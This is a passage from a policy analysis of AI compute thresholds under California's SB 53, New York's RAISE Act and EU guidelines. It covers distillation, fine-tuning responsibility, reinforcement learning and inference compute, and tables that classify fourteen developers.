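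China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation as smears. Chinese officials had already defended the practice at a July meeting with American officials in Chengdu. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing concrete, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

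Hardly anyone disputes that Chinese developers distill American models, but people disagree about how much of their progress this explains. The same US official told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

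Some of the advisory's evidence is weaker than it looks. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after the original V3 and R1, so they can have helped only with later updates. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That omission is real, but the distilled data for the original V3 could only have come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

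In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly for MiniMax, enough that it could meaningfully improve a model's later training. Interconnects describes DeepSeek's share as negligible, but the same assumption puts it at 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and about 4 billion were enough to transform the models distilled from R1. The content of DeepSeek's requests probably matters more than their volume. Some asked for politically sensitive questions to be rewritten to get past censorship, which would do little for a model's reasoning.

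*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' output, gives the best technical case that people overrate distillation. According to the post, Chinese developers use such data mainly to get a model started on hard problems, and the large gains then come from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a developer can skip this first step. Reinforcement learning alone raised that model's AIME score from about 10 to 71 percent, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

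A rival's model can still help during reinforcement learning by grading the attempts of the model being trained. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude for this. Cutting off access would therefore probably slow Chinese developers more than the blog post suggests. But the claim that such access is the main source of their progress rests largely on statements from officials who haven't shown their evidence.

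Distilling a rival's model would add little to the spending that a cost threshold counts. At $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens of the rival's answers cost $1.5 million.

### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the first version of the RAISE Act. The State Senate's text also defined "frontier model" to include "an artificial intelligence model produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", if the new model's own compute cost "exceeds five million dollars". The model being distilled had to meet the act's main compute and cost test.

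If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. A $5 million threshold would have exempted models like those distilled from R1, even if R1 had been large enough to qualify. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model cost about $1,100 to distill, or about $4.8 million including Alibaba's pre-training. The act counted only the "final training run" and did not specify whether that included pre-training by another company.

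Spending $5 million on compute to distill a model was not enough to bring a company under New York's RAISE Act, although Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) presents it as enough. The duties fell only on large developers, which had also spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A newcomer that distilled one model for $60 million would have had no duties until it distilled a second at that price.

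The clause would mostly have reached companies that had trained the teacher themselves. Suppose a company spends $300 million on a teacher, keeps it for internal use, and sells a student that cost $20 million. The company would be a large developer even without the clause, but the clause would make the student a frontier model too, so the company would need a safety protocol before selling it. This would be a gain because the public would use only the student.

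The attorney general would have had to prove a great deal against a rival that had distilled someone else's model. The act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

- The teacher had to be larger than the student, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their leading models.
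- The student had to be similar in capability. R1's largest student might qualify and its smallest surely wouldn't, but the act set no test or margin.
- The technique had to be supervised learning, so a developer that used a rival's model only to grade attempts in reinforcement learning could say that the clause didn't apply.
- Someone had to show where the training text came from. Resellers hide the buyer, and so much AI-written text is on the internet that a developer may train on a rival's output without meaning to.

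The March 2026 amendments removed the clause, as Cooley notes, and no other rule on distillation took its place. California's act never had one.

In the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) suggests that California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's, because otherwise a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a smaller model. This bypass only partly works if the same company trains both models. A company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from then on, whatever it sells, but it can release the student without the public report required for a frontier model.

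The bigger gap is in distillation between companies, where Curl's remedy would cover far too many models. If a teacher model's entire training run counted, a small model that a graduate student fine-tuned on a thousand answers from a leading chatbot would be classed as a frontier model. Counting a share of the run would be fairer, but nobody knows how to calculate the share. A minimum number of tokens would be easier to check. For example, the law could require developers above 10^25 operations to disclose every outside model that supplied more than a billion tokens of their training data. These disclosures wouldn't show which developers are near the frontier, but they would give a regulator a reason to investigate.

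### Who answers for a modified model

Fine-tuning is easier to trace than distillation because the new model contains the old one's parameters. It is also very common. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models that anyone can download.

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the "original training run" plus later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and New York copied this wording. The total is simple to calculate if one company does all the training, but if a second company fine-tunes the first one's model, it isn't clear whether the first company's compute counts toward the second's total.

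Curl thinks the statute seems to count a model's original training run toward the compute of a company that fine-tunes it, and he sees problems whether or not it does. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If the original run counted and Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might become a frontier developer, and its revenue would put it in the group with the heavier duties. If the original run didn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, and Harvey, which makes legal software, could build on open models and offer abilities at or near the frontier with little oversight.

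Airbnb has a better defense than Curl allows, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Airbnb would have used only the computing power for its own fine-tuning. A prosecutor could answer that the same sentence refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run. But "the person has used" is hard to read as "somebody else has used", so the definition probably covers only computing power the developer itself used, which would exclude Cursor and Harvey too.

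The dispute made no practical difference for the Qwen models of 2025. The flagship Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters per token, so Alibaba would have had to train it on about 760 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. That is some fifty times as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The dispute starts to matter once developers release open models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

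Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. This fallback addresses Curl's worry that Alibaba did not disclose the compute used to train Qwen, because a company modifying Qwen can compare its own compute with a fixed threshold.

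Curl proposes a middle path in which California would count the full total but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Four hypothetical companies, none of which trained the original model, show how the rules differ under a threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Company | Original run | Its own training | Full total counts | Only its own counts | Commission's one-third rule | Curl's middle path |
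|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel site | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^21 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Legal-software firm | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^21 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| First coding firm | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Second coding firm | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

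The middle path treats the travel site and the legal-software firm differently, although they did the same thing to the same model. It is also unclear what makes an AI business substantial. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a test based on AI's share of revenue could exclude Google and include a ten-person start-up. A test based on the amount of AI revenue would include Google but could miss a young company that does a lot of training.

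The yardstick of near-frontier developers doesn't settle the matter either, because an hour of fine-tuning on a near-frontier model produces another near-frontier model. Taken literally, the term would cover the travel site. It makes more sense to reserve it for companies whose own training changes what the model can do. They have something new to test and report, whereas the travel site could only pass on what the original developer already knows.

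The Commission's rule comes closer to this idea, but its threshold of a third of the original model's training compute is too high. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute and turned a model that was poor at mathematics into one that was good at it. If another company had done that work on DeepSeek's base model, it would not have become the provider under the rule. A fractional threshold also lets companies add more compute when they modify larger models. If the original training run used 10^27 operations, a company could add 3 × 10^26, three times California's threshold for covering a developer that trains a model from scratch.

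A fixed minimum avoids this. The vetoed SB 1047 had one for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. A rule that counted a model's total compute, but bound only companies that had added at least 10^25 operations themselves, would cover both coding firms and exempt the travel site and the legal-software firm. At $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, so few companies would reach the minimum unintentionally.

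No minimum of this kind covers a dangerous change that takes little computing or money. Removing a model's safeguards takes little computing, and the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 lists it as a form of post-training modification, along with giving a model new tools. Distilling a stronger model's answers into an open model can also change the open model greatly for a few thousand dollars. A separate framework, in the same collection of European studies as the work of Erben and colleagues, classifies a modified model as new based on changes in its behavior. This would cover more of these cases, but it requires someone to test the model first.

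Another argument for covering companies that modify models is that the original developer may be abroad and file nothing in California. The first company the state can easily reach may then be an American firm that fine-tuned the model. That firm can test the finished model and report incidents, but it can't describe training data it never saw, so its duties should concern the model it releases and the changes it made.

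Curl recommends that California's Department of Technology adopt the middle path, and he writes that the department can update the definition. But Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) indicates that officials can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, which the legislature must then enact. New York's new office can make rules under the RAISE Act, so it could decide sooner how to count the compute of a company that modifies a model. Its rules would still have to fit the Act, which has no exemption for companies outside the AI business.

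## Computing done after training

Critics of compute thresholds often conflate two kinds of computing that come after pre-training. The first is reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters and which SB 53 counts as training. The second is inference-time computing, the work a finished model does on a task, such as reasoning at length, making many attempts or running as a team of agents. It doesn't change the parameters, and SB 53 doesn't count it.

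Using more computing for reinforcement learning and for answering each problem became prominent with o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. o1 was a "reasoning" model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces two charts from the announcement. One shows o1's score on a hard mathematics test rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising with the amount of computing the finished model used on each problem. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a Hyperdimensional blog post from soon afterwards, argues that two versions of o1 would probably have escaped SB 1047, although the bill's drafters were aiming at the next generation of frontier models.

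### Reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 from its earlier model GPT-4o with less than 10 percent extra compute, so including o1's reinforcement learning would hardly have changed the total. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest MATH problems. Spending the same operations on more pre-training would have barely raised either score. Some of the gain came from longer reasoning at answer time, so this comparison can't fully separate the two kinds of computing. Even so, an operation of reinforcement learning improved the model far more than an operation of pre-training would have, and a law that adds them up gives them equal weight.

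This problem shrinks as developers do more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reasoning training starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, it reaches the same amount in eight months. The next tenfold increase would then multiply the cost of the whole run by more than five, so growth has to slow. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4 in 2025. Ord puts Grok 4's post-training at roughly 10^26 operations, enough to reach California's threshold without any pre-training, and doubts that it improved the model much. Total training compute was therefore most misleading around 2024, when a small amount of reinforcement learning improved models a lot.

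Reinforcement learning makes hardware-based counts of operations less reliable, because chips spend much of the time generating attempts, which uses them less fully than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. A developer that applies a pre-training rate to all its chip-hours could report twice the true number of operations for reinforcement learning.

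### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Had GPT-5 kept to that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

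Epoch AI attributes the reversal to the new reasoning methods, which let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training, with post-training still at $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, good training problems were scarce, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI instead chose to do as much reinforcement learning as it could on a smaller model.

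A ranking by training compute therefore puts two models from the same company in the wrong order. The problem extends beyond these two models. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded that level but didn't clearly beat its rivals.

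A coverage threshold is easier to get right than a ranking, because it only has to include near-frontier developers. If training GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would be a frontier developer under SB 53 however few GPT-5 took. But if GPT-5 took fewer than 10^26, it would not be a frontier model, and SB 53, had it been in force, would not have required a public report when it was released. A rival that used the lower-compute method from the start would have no earlier run above 10^26 operations to bring it under the law, so the threshold would wrongly exclude it.

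The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. It also expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs, which fits the figure of roughly 10^27 operations for the leading models of late 2026.

### How a finished model does better with more computing

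A finished model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token it handles, so a longer answer takes more computing. A reasoning model uses extra tokens to try an approach and restart if it finds a mistake. An agent also runs programs, reads the results and corrects its work. Both use inference compute serially, with each step building on the last.

Parallel use means making separate attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

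1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one success. Somebody still has to recognize the successful attempt, which is easy for a program that must pass a set of tests and hard for a business plan. A team of agents combines the two approaches. Several copies of a model work on different parts of a job and check each other's results.

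The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much computing done after training can matter. Its final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional player, when it chose moves without searching ahead. With a search that ran the same network thousands of times before each move, the rating rose to 5,185. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

### Scores at different budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of inference compute on recent language models. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 far more tokens than test designers usually allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

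| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens per attempt) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
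| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The average gain on Humanity's Last Exam combines runs with and without feedback. Models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't, as would be the case for a question whose answer nobody knows yet.

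The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the starting budgets were high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, by contrast, no model improved much beyond 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

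AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its cybersecurity tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens therefore gains about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, at fifty times the cost. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task the model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

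Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 and Opus 4 stopped improving fairly early as the budget grew, while later models generally kept improving. In cybersecurity, the time horizon of the leading models rose about 60 percent faster over the past year when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A company that runs its own model at 50 million tokens and compares the score with a rival's at 2.5 million could therefore look months closer to the frontier than it is, so the comparison has to use equal token budgets.

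### Trading training for inference

Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute improves performance as much as using three to ten times as much pre-training compute. By that estimate, matching a tenfold increase in pre-training compute takes between 10 and about 125 times as much inference compute.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this against public test results. To score 70 percent on GPQA, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The post describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times as many tokens, but its token counts give a factor of 14. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so it uses fewer operations per token. If a tenfold cut in training compute comes equally from parameters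 and data, the smaller model has about a third as many parameters, and generating 14 times the tokens takes only four to five times the operations.

A developer slightly below a threshold can make up for the missing training compute with relatively little extra inference. Tarn Labs, the invented company, trained its first model with 4 × 10^25 operations. To perform like a model trained with 10^26 operations by the same methods, the model would need between 2.5 and 7 times as much inference on each task.

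Larger gaps in training compute are harder to close with inference. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that this would work, because scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period he examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. He concludes that training compute still limits what inference can achieve. He did the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed international agreement depends on compute limits. However, he acknowledges that the data are sparse, that the training totals of most closed models are estimates, and that the analysis leaves out repeated attempts. It also groups models by training compute without separating older methods from newer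 ones, so better methods may explain some of the advantage of models with more compute.

The exchange rate between training and inference compute also depends on the task, so no single rate would work for adding the two together in a legal threshold. OpenAI released its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more.

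### What the laws leave out

Suppose a model has 10^11 active parameters and handles 10^15 tokens in a year. That takes

2 × 10^11 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^26 operations,

twice the threshold in California and New York, and none of it counts towards that threshold. The volume is realistic. Google's models were handling over 3.2 × 10^15 tokens a month in May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, so 10^15 is less than ten days of Google's traffic.

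*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies twenty ways to govern AI during use, compares how the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code treat inference. None of the three mentions it, and no threshold regime Ansari examined attaches a duty to it. The California and New York definitions, which he did not compare, also count only training and later modifications. Ansari calls the omission a loophole and writes that a capability needing 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough inference, though he cites no experiment that closed so large a gap. At the exchange rates above, closing it would take between 100 and roughly 16,000 times as much inference, if scores didn't level off first.

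Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gave an early warning about both kinds of later computing. He defined the "pretraining frontier" as the most capability that developers can get from scaling up pre-training alone, given the limits on data and money. If progress continued beyond it by other means, more companies would build leading models by more varied methods, and regulators could no longer simply watch a few giant training runs. He proposed more transparency and the monitoring of several inputs, including data and inference compute. His warning about inference still applies, but the rest is weaker now that the European Commission and the American states count reinforcement learning. The largest training runs have also kept growing, although reinforcement learning may account for much of the growth.

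Inference used to generate training data does eventually enter the training count, at least under the Commission's rule on private synthetic data. A developer can let a model reason at great length, keep the best answers, and train the next model to produce them directly. Ord explains that AlphaGo Zero improved through many rounds of this method, and that it might let a company improve its internal models quickly without outsiders noticing. Ruiloba Portilla finds this possibility harder to dismiss than heavy inference by users, but has only indirect evidence that it is happening.

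### How well the defenses hold

Defenders of compute thresholds reply first that gains from extra inference depend on a strong base model, and the evidence mostly supports this. A covered developer can also buy extra inference, and its newer, larger model will probably gain more from it. Extra inference, like better training methods, is therefore unlikely to put a small developer ahead. The reply is weaker for a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, because a model below the threshold may need only a few times more inference to reach that level.

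They also say that large-scale inference is expensive, so only companies that are easy to find can offer much of it. This is true of serving models to the public. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2025 could generate about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests typical of agents. Demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold.

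A single difficult job costs very little by comparison. A 100-million-token attempt at a simulated cyberattack costs about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, according to AISI prices quoted in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. None of the models with these prices completed the attack, but the cost would not have stopped anyone from trying. One of the largest tasks in Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program, cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An attacker needs to succeed at only a few tasks, and Ord notes that someone seeking help with a biological weapon could concentrate a great deal of inference on them. Prices are also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of tests fell 73-fold a year at the median, or 27-fold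 after he left out an outlying series and weighted the rest by precision. Even at the lower rate, a $10,000 job would cost under $400 a year later.

The last reply is that a law could count more than pre-training compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in the weeks after Newsom's veto, suggests considering reinforcement learning or even inference compute as well. Ord describes a more specific version, with one threshold at 10^26 operations of pre-training and a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference. He warns that this would blur a clear rule. Training models to reason is now routine, so the lower threshold would also cover far more developers than it would have when he wrote. It would apply to most serious language models, including many that are more than a year behind the frontier.

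### What an inference indicator would measure

The yearly total in the worked example is the wrong quantity to use because it measures how popular a model is. A company could reach 10^15 tokens by answering a trillion simple questions with a thousand tokens each, without making any answer better. Capability depends on how much computing goes into a single task, and that amount is tiny compared with a training run. Epoch AI allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt in MirrorCode. For the model with 10^11 active parameters, that is 2 × 10^21 operations, or 1/50,000 of California's threshold.

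An indicator would therefore have to measure the most inference a developer uses or sells for a single task, including every attempt and every agent working on it. Tokens are easy to count, but a token takes more computation in some models than in others. Counting operations accounts for model size but misses the time chips spend moving data in and out of memory, which often limits how fast they generate text. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

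Computing done after training is also a poor test of which companies a law covers, partly because nobody can see all of it. A customer can split one job among several accounts or companies, or run an open model on its own chips. Checking for this would mean monitoring individual requests, which Ansari says raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training runs. A developer could also change the total overnight by raising a limit in its software.

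The budget is more useful as a condition on safety tests, because a finding that a model is safe holds only up to the budget the testers used. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped its tests at 10 million tokens could truthfully report that its model had failed, even though a customer using 30 million might succeed with the same model. At the list price for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has completed the attack, 30 million tokens would cost at most $3,750.

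Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to account for inference compute. SB 53 doesn't specify how much inference compute developers must use in the risk assessments they summarize. A legislature could require developers to publish results at several inference budgets, including the largest they sell, and to test again before raising that limit. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't limit how much inference compute people use, so it would have to test at the largest budget a determined user could afford.

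## Which developers the tests misclassify

Applying the coverage tests to fourteen real developers shows how much these weaknesses matter. Classifying a developer requires the size of its largest training run, its 2025 revenue (which decides its status under SB 53 in 2026) and the capability of its best model. Capability scores are public and fairly current, but private companies often keep their revenue secret, and outsiders have few compute estimates for the newest American models.

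### The yardstick as a score

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5 held the record on September 1, 2025, so a developer was near-frontier on September 1, 2026 if its best model scored at least 150.

A developer's lag is the time since the record first passed its best score. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.33. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed that score on March 5, 2026, so Moonshot was about six months behind on September 1.

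The scores are given to two decimals but are less precise than that. Most of the recent scores have a 90 percent interval of about two points either side, which is nearly two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the scale. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.11 in a dataset from earlier in 2026 and 152.56 in the September data.

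### Fourteen developers

| Developer | Largest training run with an estimate | Range | 2025 revenue with affiliates | Best score on September 1, 2026 | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 2.2 × 10^25 to 2.0 × 10^26 | Over $1 billion | 161.71 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Over $1 billion | 162.48 (Claude Fable 5) | 0 |
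| Google | About 3 × 10^26 (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | 2.1 to 5.3 × 10^26 | Over $100 billion | 157.12 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 6 |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025) | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | Over $100 billion | 155.16 (Muse Spark 1.2) | 7 |
| xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4, July 2025) | 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 | Over $1 billion | 156.15 (Grok 4.6) | 7 |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Over $100 billion | 131.04 (Phi-4, December 2024) | No current score |
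| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Over $100 billion | 123.85 (Nova Pro, December 2024) | No current score |
| Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B, 2024) | 6 × 10^24 to 5.4 × 10^25 | Over $100 billion | 143.11 (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 17 |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2, July 2024) | 7 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 | Unknown, probably under $500 million | 142.51 (Mistral Medium 3.5) | 20 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 (V4-Pro, April 2026) | 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25 | Unknown | 155.18 (V4 Pro, August version) | 7 |
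| Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 (Qwen3-Max, September 2025) | 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^25 | Over $100 billion | 156.42 (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 6 |
| Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 (Kimi K2.5, January 2026) | 1.9 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 | Unknown | 157.33 (Kimi K3) | 6 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown | None known | None | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, probably under $500 million | 150.17 (Inkling-Small) | 11 |

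Except for Google's, the compute estimates come from two Epoch AI datasets, one that lists compute beside capability scores and one of models above 10^25 operations. The only recent figure for Google is a guess in an online forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, that pre-training Gemini 3 Pro took 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

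Epoch AI gives a range for Claude Opus 4. For its other estimates, the table shows a range from a third to three times the estimate. This is reasonable because when Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The revenue column is deliberately rough. The listed companies report revenue far above $500 million in their published accounts. For the private companies, the table gives only enough detail to show whether revenue is above or below $500 million, where this is known.

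Several compute figures are clearly out of date. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although leading models had probably reached about 10^27 operations by the end of the year. The figure for OpenAI is an estimate for GPT-5, which the company deliberately kept small, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. OpenAI has very likely crossed 10^26 operations by now, so the labels below treat it as above the threshold.

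### How the four tests do

The first test in the next table also triggers SB 53's basic duties, and the third triggers its heavier ones. The last test is New York's original cost test.

| Developer | Near-frontier? | 10^26 operations alone | $500 million alone | SB 53's two together | New York's original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Anthropic | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
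| Google | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| xAI | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Meta | Yes | Probably right | Right | Probably right | Probably right |
| Alibaba | Yes | False exclusion | Right | False exclusion | False exclusion |
| DeepSeek | Yes | False exclusion | Unknown | False exclusion | False exclusion |
| Moonshot | Yes | False exclusion | Unknown | False exclusion | False exclusion |
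| Thinking Machines | Barely | Unknown | Probable false exclusion | Probable false exclusion | Unknown |
| Nvidia | No | Depends on Nemotron 4 | False inclusion | Depends on Nemotron 4 | Right so far |
| Microsoft | Probably not | Unknown | Probable false inclusion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Probably not | Unknown | Probable false inclusion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | No | Probably right | Probably right | Probably right | Probably right |
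| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

SB 53's combined test classifies six of the fourteen developers correctly or probably correctly. Its four identifiable errors are all false exclusions, and the compute condition causes three of them. The revenue condition changes very little, because every developer with a known run above 10^26 operations also earns far more than $500 million. Among these fourteen, it could change the result only for Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, and perhaps for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral if they start training much larger models.

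A test based on revenue alone does better than one might expect, but only because the table is limited to AI developers. The same test applied to all companies would also cover supermarkets and airlines.

New York's cost condition would have made no clear difference either. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, the estimated total compute would cost about $690 million for Grok 4 and $210 million for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could have argued that Opus 4 fell below the cost threshold, since chips four times as productive at the same price would reduce its cost to $52 million, but Anthropic's later models are probably larger.

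Meta's classification is marked "probably right" because the latest compute estimate for one of its models predates the Muse series. A Muse model would need only twice the training compute of Llama 4 Behemoth to exceed the compute threshold, and the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

### Chinese developers below the line

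The compute threshold most clearly misclassifies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. All three were six or seven months behind the leader in September, about the same as Google, Meta and xAI, but none has a known training run above 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

Comparing DeepSeek with xAI shows that compute is only loosely related to capability. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the operations used for Grok 4, yet V4-Pro scored 149.24, more than two points higher than Grok 4, which came out nine months earlier. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, nine months of better methods would explain only a little more than a twofold difference in compute.

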